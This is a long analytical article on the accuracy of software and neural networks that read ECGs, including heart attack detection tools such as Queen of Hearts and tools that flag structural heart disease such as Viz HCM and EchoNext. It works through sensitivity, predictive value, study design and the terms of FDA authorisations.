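Conventional ECG programs recognise a normal rhythm far better than an abnormal one. In a 2007 study by Shah and Rubin, a program identified normal (sinus) rhythm in 1,666 of 1,753 ECGs, or 95%. *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12‑lead ECG interpretation* (Herman, Demolder and colleagues, 2024) cites a reported accuracy of 54% for other rhythms.

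They tried to do better with six neural networks that together look for 20 common patterns. Several of the researchers work for Powerful Medical, the Slovak company behind the system. They trained the networks on 932,711 ECGs from 173,949 patients at a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium, and tested them on 4,122 ECGs from other patients. Of these, 1,946 came from Aalst and the rest from public collections, including some from Brazil, Germany and China. Two expert cardiologists read the ECGs to set the reference standard, and the researchers discarded any ECG on which the two disagreed.

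The head-to-head comparison with Marquette 12SL used only the Aalst ECGs. On a combined measure of sensitivity and positive predictive value, called the F1 score, the networks did better on 13 of the 20 patterns and no worse on the other seven. A selection shows where the gains were:

| Finding | ECGs with it | Sensitivity, networks | Sensitivity, 12SL | Specificity, networks | Specificity, 12SL |
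|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | 100 | 93.0% | 88.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% |
| Atrial flutter | 54 | 96.3% | 83.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Paced rhythm | 242 | 97.9% | 70.2% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| Left bundle branch block | 126 | 92.9% | 89.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% |
| Left posterior fascicular block | 74 | 86.5% | 33.8% | 97.1% | 98.5% |
| Higher-degree block between atria and ventricles | 100 | 76.0% | 36.0% | 92.6% | 99.3% |
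| Thickened ventricle | 29 | 100% | 75.9% | 89.0% | 92.3% |

The networks were only slightly better at detecting atrial fibrillation, but they found paced rhythms and several conduction blocks that 12SL often missed. As a result, they usually produced a few more false alarms. A separate component measured the intervals. On 92 ECGs that experts had marked by hand, its QT intervals differed from theirs by 4.1 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 11.0. This is well within the accepted limits, but if the errors follow a bell curve, nearly one reading in ten is off by more than 20 milliseconds.

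The training labels came from 12SL itself. A network can be more accurate than the program that labelled its examples if the labelling mistakes are scattered, because most similar traces will still have the right label. But it will copy any mistake the program makes consistently.

The comparison probably favors the networks because it used the 2005 version of 12SL, and physicians at Cedars-Sinai had to edit the program's newer versions much less. Discarding the disputed ECGs also makes both systems look better than they would in a clinic, because those ECGs are often the hard ones. Disputes can be common. In *Deep learning-based analysis of 12-lead electrocardiograms in school-age children*, three physicians gave the same initial reading for only 71% of the ECGs, and in three of the disputed cases at least one of them had missed a complete block between atria and ventricles.

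Herman and colleagues describe the results on ECGs from outside Aalst as comparable. Going by the published totals, the networks caught 55 of 85 cases of higher-degree block from elsewhere (65%), compared with 76 of 100 from Aalst. Most of the evidence is also retrospective. Only three of the 20 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, a systematic review from September 2026, were prospective.

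### ECG-GPT

Khunte, Sangha and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-based automated interpretation of images of electrocardiograms*, built ECG-GPT, a model that writes a whole report from a picture of a 12-lead ECG. One half of the model converts the picture into numbers, and the other half, an early language model called GPT-2, turns the numbers into sentences. They trained it on 2.9 million ECG images from the Yale New Haven health system, recorded between 2000 and 2022 and paired with the hospital's own reports.

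The main test used 250,589 ECGs from 57,860 Yale patients whose data was not used in training. Further tests covered about 3.8 million ECGs from hospitals in New York, Texas and Missouri, and from a Brazilian telehealth network, the UK Biobank (a large research cohort) and a German dataset. The researchers searched the generated reports for 26 findings and checked each against the reference. Accuracy at Yale ranged from 93% to 99.9% across the findings. For atrial fibrillation, sensitivity was 86.2% and positive predictive value was 85.3%.

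The reference standard at Yale was the hospital's finished report, certified by a cardiologist. As at Cedars-Sinai, such a report usually begins as a computer draft. If the cardiologist let a wrong draft stand, ECG-GPT's reading was scored as correct if it repeated the mistake and as wrong if it didn't. Yale hadn't kept the drafts separately, so Khunte and colleagues couldn't compare their model with the existing program. They think it probably matches or beats such programs, because it did better on 827 Brazilian ECGs with more careful labels than on the 2.2 million with routine ones. But this argument is indirect, and the figures for the smaller set imply only 13 cases of atrial fibrillation.

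Researchers trained ECG-GPT on clean images generated from digital recordings. On images stored by hospitals, it remained accurate for some findings but not others. In Houston, it still detected 83.7% of atrial fibrillation cases, but its PPV for premature ventricular beats dropped from 79.9% at Yale to 13.9%, so about six in seven of its reports of these beats there were wrong. At Mount Sinai in New York, its sensitivity for left anterior fascicular block, a common partial block, was 77.6% on generated images and 45.3% on stored ones.

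### Accurate on average, weak on rare findings

Accuracy can be misleading. For complete heart block, in which no impulses pass from the atria to the ventricles, ECG-GPT had an accuracy of 99.8% but a sensitivity of 69.3% and a PPV of 26.0%. For every 100 patients with complete block, the model detected 69, missed 31 and wrongly diagnosed it in about 197 others, a total of 228 mistakes. A program that never reported complete block would make only 100 mistakes and so would be more accurate. This happens whenever the PPV is below 50%, because false alarms then outnumber the cases found. The same was true of acute heart attack, for which accuracy was 98.5%, sensitivity 71.1% and PPV 25.5%.

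Accuracy can be high even when a program misses many cases of a rare finding, because it counts every ECG equally and nearly all ECGs lack that finding. Averaging across findings can similarly hide poor detection of a serious one. The six networks had a sensitivity of 86.4% for conduction abnormalities as a group, but that average includes 99.4% for right bundle branch block, which is often harmless, and 70.8% for higher-degree block, which may need a pacemaker urgently.

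The usual way to reduce missed cases is to lower the threshold, but ECG-GPT has no threshold because it either writes a sentence reporting a finding or doesn't. Because this output is yes or no, each of its published AUC values is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Its AUC for complete block is 0.846, even though it misses three in ten cases.

Catching more rare cases also brings more false alarms. Suppose that one hospital ECG in 500 shows a higher-degree block, so that 10,000 ECGs contain 20 of them. On the Aalst figures, the networks would catch 15 and raise about 740 false alarms, while 12SL would catch seven and raise about 70. These estimates are rough because they rest on 11 false alarms by the networks and one by 12SL. The extra alarms might be acceptable on a ward with a cardiologist nearby, but not in a clinic that sends every flagged patient to hospital by ambulance.

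Some findings are so rare that a program may hardly ever get them right. The Wolff–Parkinson–White (WPW) pattern signals an extra electrical connection between the atria and ventricles, which can cause dangerously fast rhythms. In *Asymptomatic WPW Pattern Detected by School ECG Screening*, specialists confirmed the pattern in children whose automated reports had missed it and suggested heart attack damage or conduction defects instead. ECG-GPT was 99.9% accurate on WPW but missed more than a third of the cases. Physicians at Cedars-Sinai changed 26 reports in which 12SL had printed the WPW label, and they removed the label from 22 of them.

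Software that only picks out normal ECGs doesn't have to name rare diseases, but it can still label an ECG that shows one as normal. Ribeiro, Abreu and colleagues, in *AI‐ECG for Normal ECG Detection in a Large‐Scale Telehealth Network*, built a neural network to pick out normal ECGs for a Brazilian service that reads about 7,000 ECGs a day. They tested it on 10,369 ECGs in the live workflow without showing its output to the cardiologists. With one of their two thresholds, they aimed for at least 95% of the ECGs called normal to be truly normal. That target allows one in 20 "normal" results to be wrong, and it counts a missed complete block the same as a missed slight tilt in the electrical axis, which is much less serious.

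### The human alternative

The review summarised by NEJM Journal Watch found that human readers are far from perfect, but comparisons of people and software on the same ECGs are more informative. In *Validation of Deep Learning System for Comprehensive 12-Lead ECG Interpretation*, Herman, Demolder and colleagues compared their six networks with three general practitioners and six cardiologists. For rhythm, the F1 scores (1 is perfect) were 0.957 for the networks, 0.771 for the average general practitioner and 0.905 for the average cardiologist. For conduction, they were 0.893, 0.714 and 0.851, in the same order. Three general practitioners are a small sample, but their average scores were well below those of the networks.

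The ranking depends on the finding, as complete heart block shows. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence-powered smartphone application in the UK clinical settings*, British healthcare professionals recognised it in 63.2% of attempts, compared with 85.5% for atrial fibrillation, 55.3% for atrial flutter and 51.3% for left bundle branch block. The app, PMcardio, also from Powerful Medical, scored 100% on all eight types of ECG. A perfect score suggests that the test used a few clear textbook traces, so it is weak evidence of accuracy on everyday recordings. In *Assessment of the competence in electrocardiographic interpretation among Arabic resident doctors*, 76.7% of 630 hospital residents in eight Arab countries recognised complete block and 71.1% recognised atrial fibrillation.

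Even the 2005 version of 12SL (88.0%) was at least as good as these groups on atrial fibrillation. It was far worse than they were on the more severe heart blocks (36.0%), where the newer software (around 70%) was about level with them. The comparison is loose because the ECGs differed and because quiz-takers, unlike a nurse on a night shift, know that something is probably wrong with the trace. In *Competency in ECG Interpretation and Arrhythmias Management among Critical Care Nurses*, critical care nurses in Saudi Arabia identified an average of 6.45 out of 10 rhythm strips, and only 14.9% identified all ten.

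In practice, most non-specialists see the trace and the printed computer reading together. Seeing a computer reading improved accuracy by 12.9% for primary care physicians and 16.2% for nurses, according to *Impact of computer interpreted ECGs on the accuracy of healthcare*. Whether a reading still helps when it is wrong is a separate question.

A clinician can also see the patient, and can act sensibly without an exact ECG diagnosis. In *Assessment of real-time electrocardiogram effects on interpretation quality by emergency physicians*, senior emergency physicians often disagreed with the cardiologists about major abnormalities but still judged the urgency of the ECG correctly in 82% of cases.

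## Detecting heart attacks before a specialist has looked

Most heart attacks begin when a blood clot forms in a coronary artery, which supplies the heart muscle. If the clot blocks the artery completely, the muscle beyond it starts to die within about half an hour, and the damage spreads through the heart wall over the next few hours. In a catheter laboratory, cardiologists can reopen the artery by threading a thin tube to the heart, inflating a balloon inside the blockage and leaving a metal stent in place. American guidelines aim for the balloon to be inflated within 90 minutes of the patient's first contact with medical staff.

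Doctors rely largely on the ECG to decide who gets immediate treatment in the catheter laboratory. In an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI), the ST segment rises above a set threshold (one millimetre in most leads) in at least two neighbouring leads. Patients whose traces don't meet this criterion usually wait for blood tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, and may not reach the catheter laboratory until the next day.

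### Blocked arteries without the textbook pattern

Some completely blocked arteries never produce the required ST elevation. No standard lead faces the back wall of the heart, so a blockage there often shows up only as a lowered ST segment in the front leads. In the first minutes of a heart attack, the T wave may grow tall and broad before the ST segment moves. In other patients, especially those with small QRS complexes, the ST segment rises by less than the threshold. Doctors increasingly group all of these with the textbook cases as occlusion myocardial infarction (OMI), a category based on the state of the artery instead of the shape of the trace.

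Estimates of how often the textbook ECG pattern is missing depend on what people count. Powerful Medical's *Detect Acute Heart Attacks with Queen of Hearts™ AI ECG*, a product page, says the pattern is missing in half of heart attacks with a blocked artery. Robert Herman, the company's co-founder and chief medical officer, says up to 40% of all heart attacks produce atypical ECGs. UPMC (2023), the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system, estimates that almost two-thirds of heart attacks involve a severe blockage without the textbook pattern, but a severe blockage isn't always complete.

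The ST segment can also rise when no artery is blocked. Common causes are a thickened left ventricle, inflammation of the sac around the heart, and a harmless variant seen in many young people.

### Calling in the catheter laboratory

Before a cardiologist has seen the ECG, an ambulance crew that suspects a STEMI may drive past the nearest hospital to one with a catheter laboratory, or an emergency physician may call in the catheter team, which at night means waking several people. A false alarm wastes the team's time and may put the patient through an unnecessary invasive test, while a missed case can delay treatment by hours. Powerful Medical estimates that 25% to 40% of these calls are false alarms, and that 83% of STEMI patients who first reach a hospital without a catheter laboratory wait too long for treatment.

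Conventional programs in ambulances tend to miss heart attacks rather than raise false alarms. Bhalla and colleagues (2013), in *Prehospital Electrocardiographic Computer Identification of ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, tested one on ambulance ECGs from 100 patients with a STEMI and 100 without. The program identified 58 of the heart attacks and raised no false alarms. With samples this small, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 67%, and the true false alarm rate as high as 3.6%. At that upper limit, there would be 36 false alarms for every 1,000 patients without a heart attack, which could easily outnumber the real cases.

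### The dispute over "normal" triage ECGs

Emergency departments try to record an ECG within ten minutes of a patient arriving with chest pain and have a doctor look at it immediately, which usually means interrupting the doctor's work with another patient. If the program's "normal" readings were reliable, staff could set those ECGs aside and interrupt doctors less often.

In *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) suggested that doctors may not need to review triage ECGs that a computer program classifies as normal. The program classified 222 of 855 triage ECGs as normal, and cardiologists disagreed on 13 of them. Two emergency physicians then reviewed the 13, and one would have changed the initial care of one patient. Hughes and colleagues put the program's negative predictive value at 99%.

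One event in 222 is a rate of 0.45%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.01% to 2.5%. Among 10,000 "normal" traces, that is between one and 250 patients who needed different care. The study also relied on doctors' opinions of the trace, so it could not count blocked arteries that all the readers had overlooked. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 patients with a "normal" ECG is having a heart attack, a study would need to follow up about 3,000 such patients and find no missed heart attacks.

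Litell, Meyers and Smith (2019) replied in *Emergency physicians should be shown all triage ECGs* with cases of heart attacks in patients whose ECGs the computer had called normal. McLaren and colleagues (2024) reviewed seven years of emergency catheter laboratory calls at Canadian hospitals and found more patients whose first ECG had been labelled normal. Stephen Smith, one of the doctors behind these replies, is not neutral, since Powerful Medical quotes him as saying that its heart attack software builds on decades of his group's ECG research. Still, the cases show that the program can call an ECG normal when the patient is having a heart attack.

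I think both sides can be right, because they divide by different totals. Suppose that an emergency department records 10,000 triage ECGs, the program labels 2,600 of them normal, and 50 patients have a blocked artery, two of them in the "normal" group. The program is then right about 99.9% of the 2,600 "normal" traces (its negative predictive value), but it misses 4% of the 50 blocked arteries. Doctors would have to read 1,300 "normal" traces for a chance to catch one of these patients, which takes about five and a half hours at 15 seconds each. That seems worth the time to find a heart attack, although the estimate leaves out the harm that interruptions do to other patients. It also assumes that the doctor would spot what the program missed, and an emergency physician may well agree with a printout that labels a subtle trace "normal".

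### Networks trained on blocked arteries

Queen of Hearts, part of Powerful Medical's PMcardio app, is a neural network for detecting blocked arteries from 12-lead ECGs. Its developers took the training labels from blood tests and from angiography, an X-ray of the coronary arteries, so the network could learn from ECGs that people had misread.

Herman and colleagues tested it in a 2024 paper in *European Heart Journal – Digital Health*, on 3,254 ECGs from 2,222 patients with a suspected heart attack or related condition. The table also applies their results to an imaginary 2,000 patients with chest pain, 100 of whom have a blocked artery:

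| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Blocked arteries found, of 100 | False alarms among the other 1,900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ST-elevation criteria | 32.5% | 97.7% | about 33 | about 44 |
| ECG experts | 73.0% | 95.7% | 73 | about 82 |
| Queen of Hearts | 80.6% | 93.7% | about 81 | about 120 |

The network finds more than twice as many blocked arteries as the standard criteria, but also raises more than twice as many false alarms. This seems to conflict with Powerful Medical's claim of 81% fewer false positives, but that figure comes from a different kind of study.

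That study, published in 2025, covered three American centres, including UC Davis and UTHealth Houston. UTHealth Houston's *Groundbreaking study shows AI benefits in heart attack detection* (2025) names Herman as its lead author. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AI dramatically improves the detection of severe heart attacks*, all 1,032 patients had triggered an emergency call for treatment between January 2020 and May 2024, and 601 of them had a STEMI or an equivalent blockage. On the first ECG, the network identified 553 of the 601 (92%), compared with 427 (71%) for the hospitals' usual triage. The published false-positive rates were 7.9% for the network and 41.8% for usual triage.

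The 41.8% is the 431 patients without a confirmed heart attack divided by all 1,032. All 431 count as mistakes by usual triage, because the study included only people for whom someone had already raised the alarm. Dismissing alarms by coin toss would have halved the false alarms in this group. If the network's 7.9% has the same denominator, it wrongly flagged about 82 of the 431, or 19%. These were hard cases that had already misled a clinician, so the rate among ordinary chest pain patients should be lower. The study can't show how much lower. It also can't show how many patients the network would have caught after everyone else had missed them, because those patients never entered the study.

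Powerful Medical's *Performance of Artificial Intelligence Powered ECG Analysis* (March 2026) reports higher sensitivity and specificity for AI than for standard ECG reading, with angiography as the reference standard. This validation has the same limitation, because its patients were already on their way to the catheter laboratory.

The American College of Cardiology's *AI Model Shows High Accuracy in Heart Attack Detection* (2025) describes a free, open-source model for reading ECGs that did better than expert clinicians at detecting blocked arteries and about as well as a troponin T test. Matching the blood test would be useful in an ambulance, because troponin can take hours to rise and an ECG takes a few minutes.

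### Randomised trials

A network that detects more blocked arteries helps patients only if the alerts lead to earlier treatment. The largest trial testing this is DIFOCCULT-3, a Turkish study of about 6,000 patients that began recruiting in October 2024. It compares care based on the OMI classification, supported by Queen of Hearts, with care based on the usual STEMI criteria. Its main outcome is death within a year.

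Powerful Medical (2025) announced positive early results in October 2025 and reports on its product page that patients in the AI group had their arteries reopened faster. This is encouraging, but the trial can't isolate the software's contribution because doctors in the AI group also had a rule to treat more kinds of ECG as emergencies. That rule alone would probably have sped up treatment.

The company expected survival data in 2026, and its website still lists the trial as active. Even with 6,000 patients, the trial may be too small to settle the question. If one patient in ten dies within a year, a trial of this size would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about two percentage points, but would probably miss a smaller but still worthwhile one.

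TITAN OMI, a 500-patient trial that began recruiting in August 2025, is testing whether the software helps patients with a suspected heart attack but no typical STEMI pattern. It is large enough to measure the speed of diagnosis and treatment, but probably too small to show an effect on survival. Powerful Medical also reports that time to treatment fell by an average of 48 minutes after hospitals introduced the tool. Before-and-after comparisons like this are weaker evidence, because hospitals that adopt new software often reorganise their emergency care at the same time.

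### The tool the FDA authorised in September 2026

In September 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised Queen of Hearts through its De Novo route, which is for new types of device. Powerful Medical (2026) described this as the world's first FDA authorisation of an AI ECG tool for detecting acute heart attacks that need urgent review by a cardiologist. The qualification about urgent review matters because AliveCor was already selling an FDA-cleared system, Kardia 12L, whose software also reports heart attacks.

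Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* is much narrower than its marketing. In the United States, the tool is for patients aged 22 or over in emergency departments and ambulances who have symptoms of a possible heart attack and whose first ECG has been read as low or indeterminate risk. Healthcare professionals must use it alongside standard care and may not base treatment on its output alone, and a qualified cardiology specialist should review its findings. A nurse or paramedic can therefore use an alert to get a cardiologist's attention sooner, but not in place of the cardiologist's review.

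Under these terms, a negative result does not rule out a heart attack, and staff should not change standard care because of it. Most of the advertised reduction in false alarms would come from doctors cancelling calls to the catheter team after a negative result, which the terms do not allow. The authorisation also does not settle the triage dispute, because a negative result from Queen of Hearts is no reason to keep an ECG from a doctor.

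The patients in the American study also differ from those the authorisation covers. The study selected people whose doctors had been worried enough to call the catheter team, whereas the authorised use starts with an ECG that raised little concern. The closest match is the 174 patients whose heart attacks usual triage had missed on the first ECG. The network must have caught at least 126 of them (72%), because it missed only 48 heart attacks in total. That is impressive for ECGs on which a clinician had already missed the heart attack, but somebody eventually raised the alarm for all of these patients. None of these accuracy figures come from the FDA's own review.

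In Europe, the rules for the company's OMI model require the user to be a professional trained in reading ECGs, and treat the output as advice only. The instructions for use also exclude chronic total occlusions (arteries blocked for months or longer) as the cause of the patient's symptoms. The network does not yet compare an ECG with earlier ones, although a change between two ECGs taken 15 minutes apart often convinces a doctor that an artery is closing. Staff can run the software on each new trace, but they have to compare the traces themselves.

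Yesil (2026), a doctor who works on medical AI, warns in the blog post *FDA clears AI to spot hidden heart attacks* that emergency staff already get too many alerts and will ignore the tool if it adds many false ones. In the imaginary group of 2,000 patients, three in five of its alerts would be false. That may be acceptable when a cardiologist can check the trace within a minute or two, but a small hospital with nobody to ask would have to either send every flagged patient for emergency treatment or ignore some of the alerts.

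## Software that flags heart disease a reader cannot confirm from the trace

A cardiologist can check a heart attack alert against the ST segment and overrule it if it looks wrong. Newer software flags weak pumping, thickened heart muscle, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, and narrowed or leaking valves, which often leave no sign on a 12-lead ECG that a person would recognise. Doctors normally diagnose these conditions with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and the software's neural networks learn from ECGs labelled with the scan results.

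A specialist's second look at the trace adds little. EchoNext, developed by researchers at Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian, scored 77% on a test of 3,200 ECGs, while cardiologists scored 64%, according to TechTarget's *OpenEvidence brings AI-powered heart disease detection to doctors*. Shryock (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI tool flags hidden heart disease from a standard ECG*, reports a company claim that EchoNext also beat cardiologists who had AI assistance. A cardiologist who rejected flags by eye would therefore probably reject many correct ones. Confirming a flag requires an echocardiogram, which someone has to order.

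### Viz HCM and the arithmetic of a rare disease

Hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM) is an inherited thickening of the heart muscle that can cause sudden death. *Artificial Intelligence for the Detection of Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy From Standard Electrocardiogram* (Park, Kermanshahchi and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that about one person in 500 has HCM and that up to 85% of cases in the United States may be undiagnosed. Viz HCM, made by Viz.ai, reads a 12-lead ECG and either flags suspected HCM or doesn't.

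The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Viz HCM* describes the main study, which used past records from three Massachusetts hospitals. The software flagged 199 of 291 patients with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (HCM), a sensitivity of 68.4% (95% confidence interval 62.8% to 73.5%). It flagged 25 of 2,905 patients without HCM, a specificity of 99.1% (98.7% to 99.4%). In this sample 89% of the flags were correct, but one patient in eleven had HCM. With the same sensitivity and specificity, a smaller share of flags would be correct where the disease is rarer.

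Among 10,000 people with the usual prevalence of 0.2%, 20 have HCM. The software flags 68.4% of them, which is about 14, and misses six. The other 9,980 people don't have HCM, and at a false alarm rate of 25 in 2,905 (0.86%) the software flags 86 of them:

| | HCM | No HCM | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 14 | 86 | 100 |
| **Not flagged** | 6 | 9,894 | 9,900 |
| **Total** | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

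About one flag in seven is correct, which matches the FDA's positive predictive value of 13.7% (10.1% to 19.9%). That share depends heavily on both specificity and prevalence. False alarms range from about 60 to about 130 across the confidence interval for specificity. Some estimates put HCM as high as 1.4% of adults, and at that rate more than half of the flags would be correct.

Flaws in the reference standard could make the software look worse or better than it is. Patients could count as free of HCM simply because their charts didn't mention it, so a few of the 25 false alarms may have been undiagnosed cases. But the FDA's summary names the Cornell and Sokolow–Lyon criteria, which both measure wave height on the ECG, as the means of confirming HCM. If the cardiologists relied on them, the reference standard used some of the same evidence as the software, which would inflate the software's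 measured accuracy.

Sensitivity for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy was 61.2% in women (52.8% to 68.9%) and 75.0% in men (67.5% to 81.2%). The intervals barely overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The area under the curve was similar (0.979 for women, 0.971 for men), and women had fewer false alarms. The software seems to rank women's ECGs as well as men's but give them lower scores, so a single cut-off misses more of the women with the disease. A lower cut-off for women might narrow the gap but cause some extra false alarms.

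At one hospital, sensitivity was 57.5% (46.1% to 68.2%), compared with 73.9% (65.0% to 81.2%) and 70.1% (60.8% to 78.0%) at the other two. The low figure comes from 73 patients, so chance may explain part of it. This hospital is presumably the one in Salem, since the other two are in the Boston area.

Park and colleagues, three of whom work for Viz.ai, tested the software at Cedars-Sinai against heart MRI, a more reliable reference standard. It detected 87 of 150 patients with HCM, or 58%. By the published counts, it detected 66% of the men and 44% of the women, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, race, and the degree and location of muscle thickening. It detected 24 of the 29 patients whose thickening was mainly at the tip of the heart, but only 59 of the 114 with the more common thickening in the wall between the ventricles.

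The software raised no false alarms among the 83 controls in that study, but none of them had heart muscle disease. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* lists the conditions that HCM can resemble, including thickening from high blood pressure and the enlarged hearts of athletes. People like these are probably the main source of false alarms in practice. With only 83 controls, the actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 4.4%.

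### Weak pumping

The ejection fraction is the share of blood in the left ventricle that each beat pumps out. A healthy heart pumps out at least 50%. At 40% or below, drugs can relieve symptoms and prolong life, but many patients have no symptoms at first.

*Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested a neural network that the Mayo Clinic developed and the company Anumana turned into a product. Anumana paid for the study, but Mayo held the data and did the analysis. Hospitals in Boston, New York, Rapid City and Salt Lake City supplied the records of 16,000 adults who had an ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days of each other. None of the four had been a main training site. The researchers finalized the software and its cut-off before testing. The software would pass if the lower ends of the confidence intervals for sensitivity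 and specificity both exceeded 80%.

The software passed. Of the 13,960 patients with usable ECGs, 1,096 (7.9%) had an ejection fraction of 40% or less. Sensitivity was 84.5% (82.2% to 86.6%), specificity 83.6% (82.9% to 84.2%), PPV 30.5% and NPV 98.4%. The software missed about 170 of the 1,096 patients and raised about 2,100 false alarms. Around 470 of the false alarms were for patients with an ejection fraction between 40% and 50%, whose hearts were weaker than normal. The software detected 92.3% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less.

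The remaining 2,040 ECGs failed the software's quality checks, mostly because the ECG machine had used an incompatible filter setting. If every rejected ECG counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the 80% target. This is a harsh way to count, because after a rejection the clinician at least knows that there is no result. Still, a hospital whose machines use that filter setting would get little from the software until the setting was changed.

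Doctors had ordered an echocardiogram for every patient in the study, and a quarter already had heart failure, so they differed from the people the tool is meant to find, who have weak hearts that nobody suspects. Encouragingly, the network did better in patients without a history of heart failure. It had lower sensitivity in people under 40 and lower specificity in people over 80, but similar results for men and women, across racial groups and with both makes of ECG machine.

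Other studies report fairly similar accuracy. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* pooled five external validations with 101,875 patients, including the one above, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. Hakim, Lee and colleagues, in *Translating Deep Learning to Clinical Practice*, report 85.8% and 83.0% for another FDA-cleared network. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two commercial tools on 1,820 pregnant women and new mothers in four countries. The tools performed well overall, but their sensitivity varied between sites.

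### EchoNext and pulmonary hypertension

EchoNext looks for several diseases at once. The FDA cleared it on 8 June 2026 through the 510(k) route as equivalent to Viz HCM, so the agency's special controls for Viz HCM also apply to it. The company's summary, which the FDA (2026) published with the clearance, covers 102,219 patients at four health systems in the United States and Canada. All had a clinically ordered ECG and an echocardiogram within 30 days. The summary describes the study as retrospective in one place but as prospectively enrolled in another.

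| What EchoNext flags | Prevalence in the study | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural heart disease | 34.8% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 61.6% |
| Weak left ventricle (ejection fraction under 45%) | 11.3% | 80.1% | 80.4% | 34.8% |
| Weak right ventricle | 3.0% | 76.8% | 82.5% | 12.1% |
| Aortic stenosis (a narrowed valve) | 4.5% | 54.9% | 80.1% | 11.8% |
| Leaking valve | 16.4% | 58.2% | 83.9% | 42.2% |
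| Pulmonary hypertension | 8.9% | 64.1% | 81.1% | 25.3% |
| Severely thickened left ventricle | 5.9% | 48.2% | 81.3% | 14.2% |

The first row looks best partly because more than a third of the patients had some form of structural disease, far more than in general practice. The software also misses nearly half of the patients with aortic stenosis and more than half of those with severe thickening, so the reliability of a negative EchoNext result depends on the disease.

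A flag for pulmonary hypertension, high pressure in the arteries of the lungs, is less likely to be correct when fewer of the patients tested have the condition. The company estimates that the PPV of its flag would drop from 25.3% to 9.5% if 3% of patients had the condition instead of 8.9%. A rival tool, Tempus ECG-PH, received clearance in August 2026 with tighter limits. According to Hodson (2026), it is for people aged 40 or over who have symptoms such as breathlessness and no known pulmonary hypertension. Those limits should raise the prevalence, and therefore the PPV. The tool's terms also rule out repeated use to monitor one patient.

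### The patient with no flag

Without specialist review, this software can do harm if someone assumes an unflagged patient is healthy or if nobody follows up a flagged one.

The six people in 10,000 whom Viz HCM misses are no worse off than without the software, as long as the result doesn't change their care. For this reason, the terms for both Viz HCM and EchoNext prohibit using a negative result to rule out follow-up. Suppose a doctor thinks a breathless patient with a family history has a 20% chance of HCM. If the software doesn't flag the patient, the chance is still about 7%, which is much too high to skip the echocardiogram. In the EchoNext study, about 15% of unflagged patients had structural heart disease.

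Carter and colleagues are more willing to rely on a negative result. They suggest that it could justify delaying an echocardiogram in patients with no other worrying findings, since only 1.6% of the unflagged patients in their study had a low ejection fraction. The argument is reasonable for that one condition, and following it would avoid many scans. But doctors also order echocardiograms to look for valve disease and other problems, which a network trained on ejection fraction can't rule out.

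The FDA's reasons for accepting the missed cases of HCM are hard to follow. According to its summary, the specificity of Viz HCM is high enough to address the risk of false negatives, but specificity is measured only in people without the disease. The FDA also relied on a usability test in which all 16 participants, all of them cardiologists, understood that a flag is not a diagnosis. It considered this adequate because other clinicians would probably be quicker to refer a patient. That is plausible when the software flags a patient, but a general practitioner might also be more easily reassured when it doesn't.

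### The flag that nobody follows up

Columbia University and NewYork-Presbyterian ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram, without telling their doctors the results. According to Columbia University's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*, the software flagged 9% of them. Only 55% of the flagged patients had an echocardiogram in the following year, and nearly three-quarters of those tested had structural heart disease.

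NewYork-Presbyterian's *Can AI Detect Hidden Heart Disease?* estimates that scanning the rest could have found about 2,000 more patients with the disease. This assumes that the disease was as common in people whom doctors saw no reason to scan, which is doubtful. Even at half the rate, scanning them would have found about 1,000. The hospital also has a financial interest, since it has invested in the company that sells EchoNext, as its *Cardiology and Heart Surgery* discloses.

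Doctors do diagnose more patients with a low ejection fraction when they are given the software's results. The EAGLE trial randomised 120 primary care teams with 22,641 patients and gave half of the teams the results of the Mayo network. Sau and Ng report that those teams newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction in 2.1% of patients, compared with 1.6% under usual care, which is one extra diagnosis for every 200 patients. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that the trial emailed clinicians to suggest an echocardiogram after a positive result, and sent further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason. A clinic that buys the software without the reminders shouldn't expect the same gain.

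A trial in Taiwan, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 hospital patients under the care of non-cardiologists. New diagnoses rose from 1.1% to 1.5%, and from 8.9% to 13.0% among patients the software rated high risk, while the number of echocardiograms hardly changed. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* attributes the gain mainly to more cardiology consultations for high-risk patients, so in that hospital the software worked by bringing in a specialist. Neither trial was an outcome trial, so neither shows whether patients live longer or stay out of hospital.

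### Are the false alarms worth it?

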